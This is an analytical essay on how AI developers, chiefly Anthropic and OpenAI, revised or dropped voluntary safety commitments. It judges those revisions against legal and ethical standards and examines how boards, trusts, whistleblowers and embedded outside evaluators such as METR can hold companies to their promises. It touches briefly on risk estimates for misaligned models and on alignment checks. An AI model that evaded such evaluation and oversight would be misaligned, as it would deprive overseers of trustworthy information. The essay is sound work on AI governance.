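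Stability stayed in the business of generating images, so the commitments were more relevant to its new leaders. The companies had promised to develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated images, and to publish safety reports on significant new models. Outsiders could look for these with each release the commitments covered. A missing report would show that Stability had not kept a promise, but it would be weak evidence of the new chief executive's effect unless Mostaque had published such reports before him. Researchers have scored companies' public conduct against the White House commitments, but a single score cannot separate one leader's record from the next.

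The changes of chief executive are well documented, but they do not show whether White or Akkaraju kept the commitments, dropped them or even considered them. The White House list did not require companies to report regularly on their compliance or to announce a withdrawal, so if either company said nothing more about its commitments, it might have been keeping them or have forgotten them.

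## How to judge a revision and the reasons given for it

When a developer openly revises a commitment, outsiders can compare the old and new texts and assess the reasons given. They need a standard because a revision usually seems sensible to its authors but feels like a betrayal to those who valued the old text. International lawyers have developed a standard for states that withdraw their declarations, and much of it can be adapted to companies.

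### When a state may withdraw a declaration

In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice held that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider its promise, but it did not explain what would make a withdrawal arbitrary. Lawyers usually answer that question by citing the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The tenth principle lists three considerations: any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Commission applied the principle to amendments as well as withdrawals. It also left the list open, which leaves room for tests that suit companies.

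A state that makes a promise freely can also decide how long it will last, so the terms of its declaration matter. In 1946 the United States accepted the court's jurisdiction and said it would give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. In April 1984 it announced that it was excluding disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later, and the court ruled that the United States was still bound by the six-month notice period. For a company, the equivalent terms are in the policy's revision clause. A board that follows this clause shows that it had the power to revise the policy, but not that it used that power well.

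Reliance, as the International Law Commission understands it, requires that people changed their position to their detriment or suffered some other harm. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but a company that copied Anthropic's policy is no worse off when Anthropic changes its own, unless it took on burdens because it expected Anthropic to bear them too. The reliance test would also let a developer withdraw its promises freely if nobody had believed them, so it is better to treat reliance as a measure of how much the developer has to put right.

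The third consideration is stricter than it sounds, because the Commission adopted the limits that treaty law places on it. A state can end a treaty over changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Hungary failed to meet this standard after it abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube. It argued that communism had fallen, that the project was no longer economic, and that scientists knew more about the environmental damage. In 1997 the court found that the new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already had provisions for adapting the project.

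A revision clause in a safety policy can count against a company that drops a commitment altogether. If the clause allows the company to adjust its safeguards as it learns more, new knowledge is a reason to adjust them, but the company needs some further reason to remove them.

A company has a weaker excuse for revising a promise if it could have foreseen the difficulty when it made the promise, because it could have written an exception for it. Some of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause commitment were easier to foresee than others. It knew in 2023 that competitors might not pause, since its own policy had an exception for a reckless rival and METR had proposed a broader one. Its disappointment with governments is a better excuse, because when it published the policy, the White House had just obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies and Britain was about to host the first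 international summit on AI safety. The best excuse is that the evidence about dangerous capabilities turned out to be so hard to interpret, which was difficult to foresee because few people had tried to test for them before.

Treaty law also prevents a state from relying on a change that its own breach caused. Amodei accepts that a leading developer accelerates the whole field, so Anthropic helped create the competition it now cites. This makes the excuse less persuasive than it would be from a company that had stayed behind the frontier. But the treaty rule would exclude the excuse only if Anthropic had really promised not to push the frontier, because otherwise speeding up the field wasn't a breach.

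### Tests for a company's revision

When a company revises a policy that has an escape clause, readers should check whether the clause already covered the company's situation. If it did, the revision let the company avoid the clause's duties, such as admitting publicly that the risk is high. If it did not, the company has given itself a way out that it never told readers about.

Williams and Freund defend Anthropic on this point. They think it had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly. Invoking the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the commitment openly, and they are probably right that this is better than stretching the meaning of the clause. But their argument compares the options Anthropic had in 2026,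 and a reader who relied on the 2023 text can still object that there was no warning in it that Anthropic might drop the commitment.

The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in an employment case, *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if it eliminated their jobs, and that it would keep this policy unless some change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April, although no such change had occurred. A divided court allowed this. It held that an employer may end an open-ended policy of this kind after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned. The dissenters thought Pacific Bell should have had to keep the policy until such a change occurred.

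Notice was an important part of that decision because it gives people time to protect themselves. An engineer who took a job because of a safety commitment can look for another one, and a customer can change supplier. For a safety policy, notice can be measured from the announcement to the date the new text takes effect, and from the announcement to the date the old text would have required something burdensome. A revision can give no notice by the first measure and plenty by the second. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did better to announce its intention in February than to wait until the day it violated the old policy.

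The weight that the stated reasons deserve depends partly on who approved the change and what they stood to gain. Delaware courts do not assume that directors acted badly because a decision benefited them, but they examine it more closely unless people with no stake approved it. Similarly, founders and employees who own shares in a developer gain from avoiding a pause, so their arguments deserve closer scrutiny. Approval by outside trustees with no shares would help if they had the power to refuse, but Anthropic only had to consult its trustees.

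The replacement should also serve the same purpose as the original text. This test separates a company that has found a better method from one that has given up the aim. A town that replaces its speed limit with more speed cameras can record how fast people drive but can no longer stop them from driving too fast. Applying the test requires identifying what the old commitment was for. The pause commitment was meant to stop a dangerous release, to warn governments if it ever took effect, and to make staff finish the safeguards in time.

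The last test is whether the company describes the change as a withdrawal. Readers who see the word "update" may not look for what was removed. Anthropic's first policy committed it to defining ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without publicly defining ASL-4, and that the main version history never explicitly flagged the change. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic was entitled to make that revision, but readers had to compare the documents to discover that it had dropped a promise.

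### Three revisions compared

The table applies these tests to OpenAI's revision of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and to Anthropic's revisions of the RSP in May 2025 and February 2026.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | RSP, May 2025 | RSP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | Added a clause about rivals without safeguards; dropped persuasion | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Dropped the pause commitment |
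| Did the old text allow revision? | Yes | Yes, by the board | Yes, by the board |
| Did anyone rely on the old text? | No documented cases | No documented cases | Claimed, with few details |
| What had changed? | Rivals might release risky models | No reason in the public summary | Politics, competition, and the difficulty of measuring risk and securing models |
| Was it foreseeable? | Yes | Yes, since insider theft is a familiar danger | Partly |
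| Would an existing exception have sufficed? | There was none for rivals | Possibly, through temporary safeguards | No |
| How much notice? | One day before the release of o3 and o4-mini | Eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 | None before it took effect; over eight months before Anthropic met a similar threshold |
| Who decided? | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | The board, after consulting the trustees | The board, after consulting the trustees |
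| What did the company gain? | Freedom to relax safeguards if a rival did | An easier standard just before it applied | Freedom from a pause that might have lasted years |
| Does the replacement do the same work? | Partly | Nothing replaced the lost protection | Partly, but it cannot stop a release |
| Did the company call it a withdrawal? | No, an update | No, "a minor revision" | No, "a comprehensive rewrite", though Karnofsky was more direct |

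The row on who decided gives each company's stated procedure, and assumes that the company followed it.

The change of May 2025 was by far the smallest, but it is the hardest to defend. Anthropic's public summary described the new footnote but didn't explain why it was needed, and nothing replaced the lost protection. The verdict depends on whether Anthropic's security already covered the insiders it was about to exclude, which outsiders don't know. If it did, the company gave up nothing in practice. Otherwise, Anthropic could not have met its own standard when it released Claude Opus 4, and it changed the standard to avoid missing it. Version 2 allowed temporary safeguards if they gave the same assurance, so the company could instead have explained publicly why the remaining risk from insiders was acceptable.

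OpenAI's revision is mixed. The clause about rivals loosened the framework, but OpenAI stated in advance the conditions for using it. OpenAI judged that neither o3 nor o4-mini had reached the High level, at which the stricter safeguards apply, so the timing was not as bad as it looks. Steven Adler said at the time that the company's list of changes was incomplete because it did not mention a reduced duty to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Whether dropping persuasion mattered depends on how much harm AI persuasion could do, which experts disagree about. OpenAI's other rules on persuasion restrict how people use its models but do not set a level at which it must hold a model back.

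The February 2026 revision removed the most and came with the fullest explanation. The Risk Reports partly replace the old commitment's warning to governments. Williams and Freund value the reports because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it went ahead, but doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release would cause as much alarm as a pause. Anthropic also took on a new duty to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same.

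METR's review of the first Risk Report gives some idea of how well the substitute works. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. So outside experts got access to private material, disagreed with the company in public and apparently caused it to improve the text. Under version 3, however, their disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to hold anything back.

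Three disputed facts could change the verdict on the February 2026 revision. If employees privately assured Habryka, as he remembers, that the company would not back out by revising the policy, its right to revise is a weaker defence. If many people took or turned down jobs because of the pause commitment, Anthropic owes more than it would if hardly anyone did. Karnofsky said that protection against state-backed hackers was out of reach. If it was only expensive, the old commitment was doing what its supporters wanted by making the company pay for security before it built more capable models.

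### When the revision is right and the promise is broken

In an online exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, the commenter 1a3orn observed that critics of the February revision tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka replied, "I think both are right!"

This position is consistent, though it may seem odd to blame someone for doing the right thing. The philosopher W. D. Ross explained why in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you stop to help the victims of an accident. You are right to stop, but the more urgent duty doesn't cancel your promise, and you still owe it to your friend to make up for breaking it. If the promise were cancelled, you would have no more reason to apologise to your friend than to a stranger.

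Courts sometimes reach a similar result when nobody has promised anything. In November 1905 a violent storm hit Duluth while the steamship *Reynolds* was tied to a dock. The crew kept it there, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the ship battered the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

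Some promises contain an unspoken exception for cases where keeping them would do serious harm, so not keeping them in those cases is no breach. A promise to come to lunch, for example, does not cover the day of a house fire. But the dangers Anthropic cited in 2026 were close to the subject of its promise. A commitment to pause while rivals might not is mainly useful when pausing has serious drawbacks, and an unspoken exception for those cases would remove most of what the commitment offered. Companies should also be held responsible for justified breaches for a practical reason. If a company can drop a promise without penalty whenever it has a good reason, it will be careless about what it promises.

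If a company justifiably breaks a commitment, its first obligation is to say that it broke the commitment, not just that its policy has changed. Karnofsky acknowledged the false impression in his own name, and Bowman admitted that the company had misjudged the politics. But Anthropic itself described *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* as "an update" to its policy.

The developer also owes an explanation for everything it removed. Anthropic explained at length why it removed the pause commitment, but Williams and Freund point out that version 3 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without saying why. They suspect that Anthropic no longer thinks these risks are likely to cause a catastrophe. That would be a good reason, but the company should have stated it.

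Repair is harder to define when a company has made a promise to the public. The company could compensate people who can show a loss, such as an employee who moved across the country for a job there because it had promised to pause. For everyone else, the closest it can come is to reduce the danger in some other way. Version 2 of the RSP offers a model. It included an exception for cases where rivals lacked equivalent safeguards, but using it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic presumably owes at least as much for going beyond that exception as it would have owed for using it.

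Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument required. They suggested easy commitments it could have added, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a sufficiently capable model. Amodei's proposal in November for mandatory safety thresholds is the kind of advocacy that could count as repair. But in September Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law, and critics of that bill have reason to think the company's record on advocacy is mixed.

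### Whether a revisable policy promises only its current version

A defender of Anthropic could argue that there was no breach to justify. On this view, a company that publishes a revisable policy promises to follow whatever version is in force and to change it only by the stated procedure, and Anthropic did both. This is close to Hubinger's defence that he had only described where the lines were.

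A company could still break the promise by ignoring the current text, as xAI appears to have done when it released a coding model that exceeded the company's threshold on the MASK test, or by changing the text in secret or without the required approval. California enforces a promise of roughly this kind under SB 53. The view also fits how most people treat ordinary company policies. A shop that shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 hasn't broken its word to next year's customers.

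But this view would let Larch release a dangerous model without breaking its promise. Larch's policy is to release no model until a laboratory has tested it for dangerous biological knowledge. On Monday the laboratory reports that the new model has such knowledge. On Tuesday the board, following its procedure exactly, amends the policy to allow release after a bad result. On Wednesday Larch releases the model. If Larch promised only to follow the current version of its policy, it kept that promise. But then it had promised only to withhold a dangerous model or announce that it wouldn't. Such a promise has some value because it keeps the public informed, but Larch would have misled people if it had called it a commitment not to release dangerous models.

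How much a revisable policy binds a company depends largely on how quickly revisions can take effect. If Larch had been required to wait 90 days before a revision took effect, it could not have released the model that week. Readers could always have counted on the existing rule for the next 90 days, which is long enough to affect many decisions about releases. With no waiting period, readers can count only on an announcement. Anthropic's policy required the board's approval, which takes some time and effort, but set no delay, and versions 2.2 and 3.0 both took effect the day Anthropic published them.

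The permitted reasons for a revision matter too. When a contract gives one side wide discretion, American courts often uphold it by requiring that side to use its discretion in good faith and not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. Read the same way, a revision clause would let a developer replace a bad test, correct a threshold or respond to something it has learned, but not remove a rule because the rule was about to apply. By this standard, the changes of May 2025 and February 2026 are both doubtful, though the February change is less so, because Anthropic believed that pausing alone would do little good and said so openly.

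The view that a company promised to follow only the current version of its policy is therefore right about documents described as current practice. It is much less convincing for a document that Anthropic called "a public commitment". Mowshowitz concludes that anyone who denies that Anthropic broke its commitments must admit that the word "commitment" was highly misleading. A developer that wants complete freedom to revise its policy can call it a plan, but a plan would reassure people less.

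### What Anthropic's record of changes reveals

Anthropic now keeps unusually detailed records of its revisions, which let outsiders apply some of the tests themselves. Its RSP page lists each version with a short summary of what changed. The page has marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so it would help if Anthropic published a list of every commitment it had removed.

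The Frontier Safety Roadmap has a better record. Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to use "because we simply can't execute" as a reason to make the goals less ambitious. It logged 12 changes between April and October 2026. Five record a completed goal, two add new goals, and one corrects a typo. The other four clarify a goal, postpone a deadline, retire a goal, and report a decision not to set a new one. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording and target dates, so readers can compare what the company said it would do with what it later counted as success.

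The postponed deadline is a good example of an honest revision, because Anthropic announced the change before the deadline, explained it and set a new date. The company had planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security by 15 May, examining how it could work on isolated networks and how that would affect productivity. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September, explaining that it wanted the staff for more urgent security improvements and had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

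In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. The original description said that the simulation would include matching physical security controls, but Anthropic admitted in the October entry that it had not focused on those, "in favor of other work". Anthropic disclosed this minor shortfall but still listed the goal as completed. Readers can dispute that label only because the archive kept the original description.

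The retired goal matters more. In February Anthropic set a target of 1 October for several measures to ensure that its models follow Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants them to behave. These included checking a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution and thoroughly testing its own arguments that the models are aligned. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It said that it had tested its arguments less extensively than intended, and that it had run the training data checks but no longer ran them routinely because they had found nothing that its other reviews missed.

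That could be a good reason to stop, since a check that duplicates others wastes effort. But a check that finds nothing may be too weak to detect a problem, and outsiders have no data to tell which is true. Anthropic said it was reconsidering which goals would do most for alignment. Until it sets new ones, the roadmap has no dated goal under that heading, although the company still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date.

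The timing also exposes a gap in version 3. Williams and Freund explain that, at the threshold for automated research, the policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Anthropic determined on 10 November, three weeks after retiring the alignment goal, that it had met that threshold. By changing the roadmap, it had reduced what the policy would require without amending the policy. Nothing suggests that it retired the goal for this reason. The log shows the sequence, but anyone who follows only the revisions of the RSP would miss it.

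Changes to the policy also make it harder to compare one Risk Report with the next. Anthropic had revised the RSP four times since February when it published its second report on 14 August. It clarified its threshold for automated research in April and rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. A model could therefore fall below a threshold in August partly because the threshold had moved. The company's overall risk ratings are easier to follow. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

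The August report also disclosed a problem that a list of revisions would not have shown. Anthropic had introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that contractors' conversations went unfiltered until April 2026. The safeguards allow exemptions for trusted users, so this may not have breached the policy. But Anthropic had said in February 2026 that it was keeping its ASL-3 protections, and readers who saw no change to that part of the text would reasonably have assumed the filters were running.

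## What makes a commitment costly to abandon

Larch's board could amend its testing policy on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday because it lost almost nothing by doing so. If it had stood to lose more by backing out than by withholding the model, even a purely self-interested board would have kept the policy. But companies make commitments when keeping them takes little sacrifice, and don't decide whether to keep them until it takes much more.

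### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The economist Thomas Schelling described an extreme case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to. Both would gain if the kidnapper could believe this promise, but the victim has no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

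Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government has this problem. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood, so they build there anyway. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is the best plan today but the planner will have reason to depart from it later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

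Safety commitments can be time-inconsistent too. Suppose Larch pledges to stop training new models if its safeguards fall behind. The pledge helps it recruit staff and win customers, which is worth $10 million now. If the safeguards do fall behind, stopping will cost $30 million, while breaking the pledge will cost $12 million in lost reputation. By then Larch has already received the $10 million benefit, so it compares $30 million with $12 million and breaks the pledge.

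Larch may have been sincere when it made the pledge. Suppose it saw a one-in-four chance that its safeguards would fall behind. The expected cost of keeping the pledge was then $7.5 million, so even a company that meant to keep it could expect a net gain of $2.5 million. For a company that planned to break it, the expected cost was only a quarter of $12 million, or $3 million, and the expected net gain was $7 million.

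But if recruits and customers can make the same calculation, they will not believe the pledge, and Larch will not get its $10 million. Larch would then do better to make breaking the pledge cost more than $30 million. People would believe the pledge, and Larch could expect to gain $2.5 million instead of nothing. So a company can have a selfish reason to make its own pledge expensive to break.

A change in leadership makes the problem worse if people blame the old leaders for the pledge. Suppose Larch's new chief executive and board would bear only a third of the reputational cost, because customers think of the pledge as the founders' idea. Breaking it would cost them $4 million. The founders would have broken this pledge too, so here the new leaders make no difference to the outcome. They would make a difference if keeping the pledge cost $8 million, because the founders would keep it and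 their successors would not. With the cost of keeping it at $30 million, the reputational cost has to be very large to hold both groups:

| Total reputational cost of breaking the pledge | Leaders who bear all of it | Leaders who bear a third |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | Break it | Break it, at a cost of $4 million |
| $36 million | Keep it | Break it, at a cost of $12 million |
| $96 million | Keep it | Keep it, since breaking it would cost $32 million |

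Contract damages and statutory penalties don't shrink in this way, because the company owes the full sum whoever runs it. New leaders may also suffer more of the reputational damage than their predecessors would have. Customers may judge a chief executive with no record almost entirely by the first promise he breaks. And some leaders will keep a promise at a loss because they think they owe it to people.

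Some evidence about the size of the gain comes from Amodei, who writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic recruited joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a safety practice to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

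The penalty is harder to measure. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors do not seem to have minded much. People in AI safety did object, though not only to the withdrawal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on its first day of trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. If these are the people Anthropic hopes to hire, their disapproval could hurt its recruiting, but nobody has published figures on how many candidates it has lost.

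### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Breaking a promise damages a company's reputation only if people can tell. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well outsiders could check the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They tried to answer each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

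The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI did best with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3 percent. Inflection and Stability AI, the two companies that had replaced their chief executives in 2024, both scored 36.7 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports. Companies did second worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4 percent. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, but those scores slightly overstate their performance because half of them made no such models and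 got the points automatically.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. The companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep thieves from learning how they guard their weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that, for each security measure, at least one company disclosed something.

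The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues also did not use leaks or press reports. OpenAI earned its top score for a period when, according to Kahn's sources, its executives were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to that team was not one of the White House commitments, but this method would probably have missed a similar failure to keep one of them.

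The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. For instance, every company described its models' capabilities, but companies that want customers would do that anyway.

Some of the same researchers run the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores what developers disclose about their models. In December 2025 they reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though they had also changed many of the questions. If companies publish less, they would score lower in a repeat of the White House study even if their conduct had not changed. More recent evidence about whether companies keep their word has come mostly from individual cases, such as the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, and from reviewers whom Anthropic has allowed to see private material.

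### Boards, trustees, employees and reviewers

Requiring the board to approve a change slows it down and makes the directors answerable for it. But the directors also answer for the company's finances, so they have the same reasons as the executives to avoid the $30 million. Kydland and Prescott suggested a stronger restraint for economic policy, a two-year delay before new rules take effect. The 90-day wait that would have stopped Larch from releasing its model that week works the same way. Directors who must act months ahead often will not know which release the change will help. A later board could probably repeal the waiting period too, unless it was in the certificate of incorporation.

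Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some power to people who would not lose money if the company kept a commitment. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They cannot veto a change to the safety policy, but they can replace directors who approved one. This takes time, and they would have to disagree with the board strongly enough to do it. Trustees also leave the trust. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, stepped down in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

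When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which suggests that this is still broadly true. The trust would have much more trouble restraining the founders than restraining a new chief executive whom they disliked.

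Protecting employees who report breaches works differently, by making breaches harder to hide. If Larch broke its pledge secretly and thought it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, its expected reputational cost would fall from $12 million to $3 million. Staff who can safely speak up make getting caught more likely, and OpenAI's old exit agreements must have made it less likely. Reports are more effective when they go to a director or the attorney general, who has less reason to ignore a complaint than the manager who made the decision. But these protections do little to prevent a developer from withdrawing a commitment openly, because there is no secret to report.

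Outside reviewers can challenge a company's reasoning even when nobody has hidden anything. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research. A lay reader would have struggled to raise these objections. Anthropic still decided how much METR could see.

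A company can also control what its reviewers publish. Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. A review that the company can suppress may help it fix problems, but does little to deter it from breaking a commitment.

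### Evaluators inside the company

METR is the only organisation in the top tier, which fulfils a pledge made in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

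Anthropic acted within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last restriction to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors.

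METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require it to redact information in narrow categories that the company defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This protection matters because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's November estimate of how much AI had sped up its research.

OpenAI appears to have moved more slowly. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise. Both companies signed the White House accord, which also called for independent evaluation, but neither pledge gave the other company or the public a right to demand it.

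Embedded evaluators make a secret breach much more likely to come out. Even if they were certain to discover one, they would only restore Larch's reputational cost to the full $12 million, still less than $30 million. They could raise that cost further if customers and officials took METR's word more seriously than a journalist's. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings.

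The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

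Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it for money. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, however, and new leaders who disliked its findings might want to end the arrangement. Anthropic's contract with METR would determine whether they could do so immediately. Ending it quietly would be hard in any case, because METR's staff would notice losing access to the building.

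### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Press accounts differed on what was delayed. The headline of Nolan's article refers to the model's release, but her text describes a delay in training. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI mentions only training.

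Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the clearest account of Amodei's essay and describes three separate measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model to January, paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers (the filters that detect harmful requests), and limited the internal use of one model until it could do more tests. It is less clear whether the release pause was still in force. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats it as current, but Rojas describes it in the past tense, and Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November. Its existing models remained available throughout.

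Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

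According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require such a delay after February 2026. Anthropic determined that it had reached the threshold for automated research on 10 November, after it had told investors about the delay, so that determination cannot have caused it.

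That earlier disclosure also partly answers the post's main objection, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A company risks a lawsuit if it puts a false statement in a prospectus, so the author accepts that the schedule really changed. METR's team may be able to check the new date from inside Anthropic.

How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial in a race" where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, though, and he expected it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to produce a median estimate that the training delay would push back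 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic had probably given up more by withholding its Mythos-class models earlier in the year.

Shareholders did not punish the company, whose shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay because, according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

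A voluntary delay is still useful evidence about the people who chose it, because a company that cared only about speed would not have moved 100 engineers away from building models. The delay also counts against the view that developers slow down only when a rule makes them, since Anthropic slowed down a little after dropping its rule. Karnofsky had argued that the company could take safety seriously without promising to pause, and he can cite this delay as an example.

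The example does not show that the old commitment was unnecessary, because commitments matter most when leaders would rather not keep them, and Anthropic's leaders wanted this delay. In February they had decided against a pause that might have lasted years. A voluntary delay also can't reassure anyone in advance. An engineer deciding in September whether to join Anthropic could not have counted on it, nor could a rival willing to slow down only if Anthropic did. A new chief executive could have cancelled the delay without breaking a promise.

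Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, but left the company to judge its own progress. He does not think voluntary commitments are enough, because a single developer that ignores safety standards could endanger the public even if most others follow them. He therefore wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

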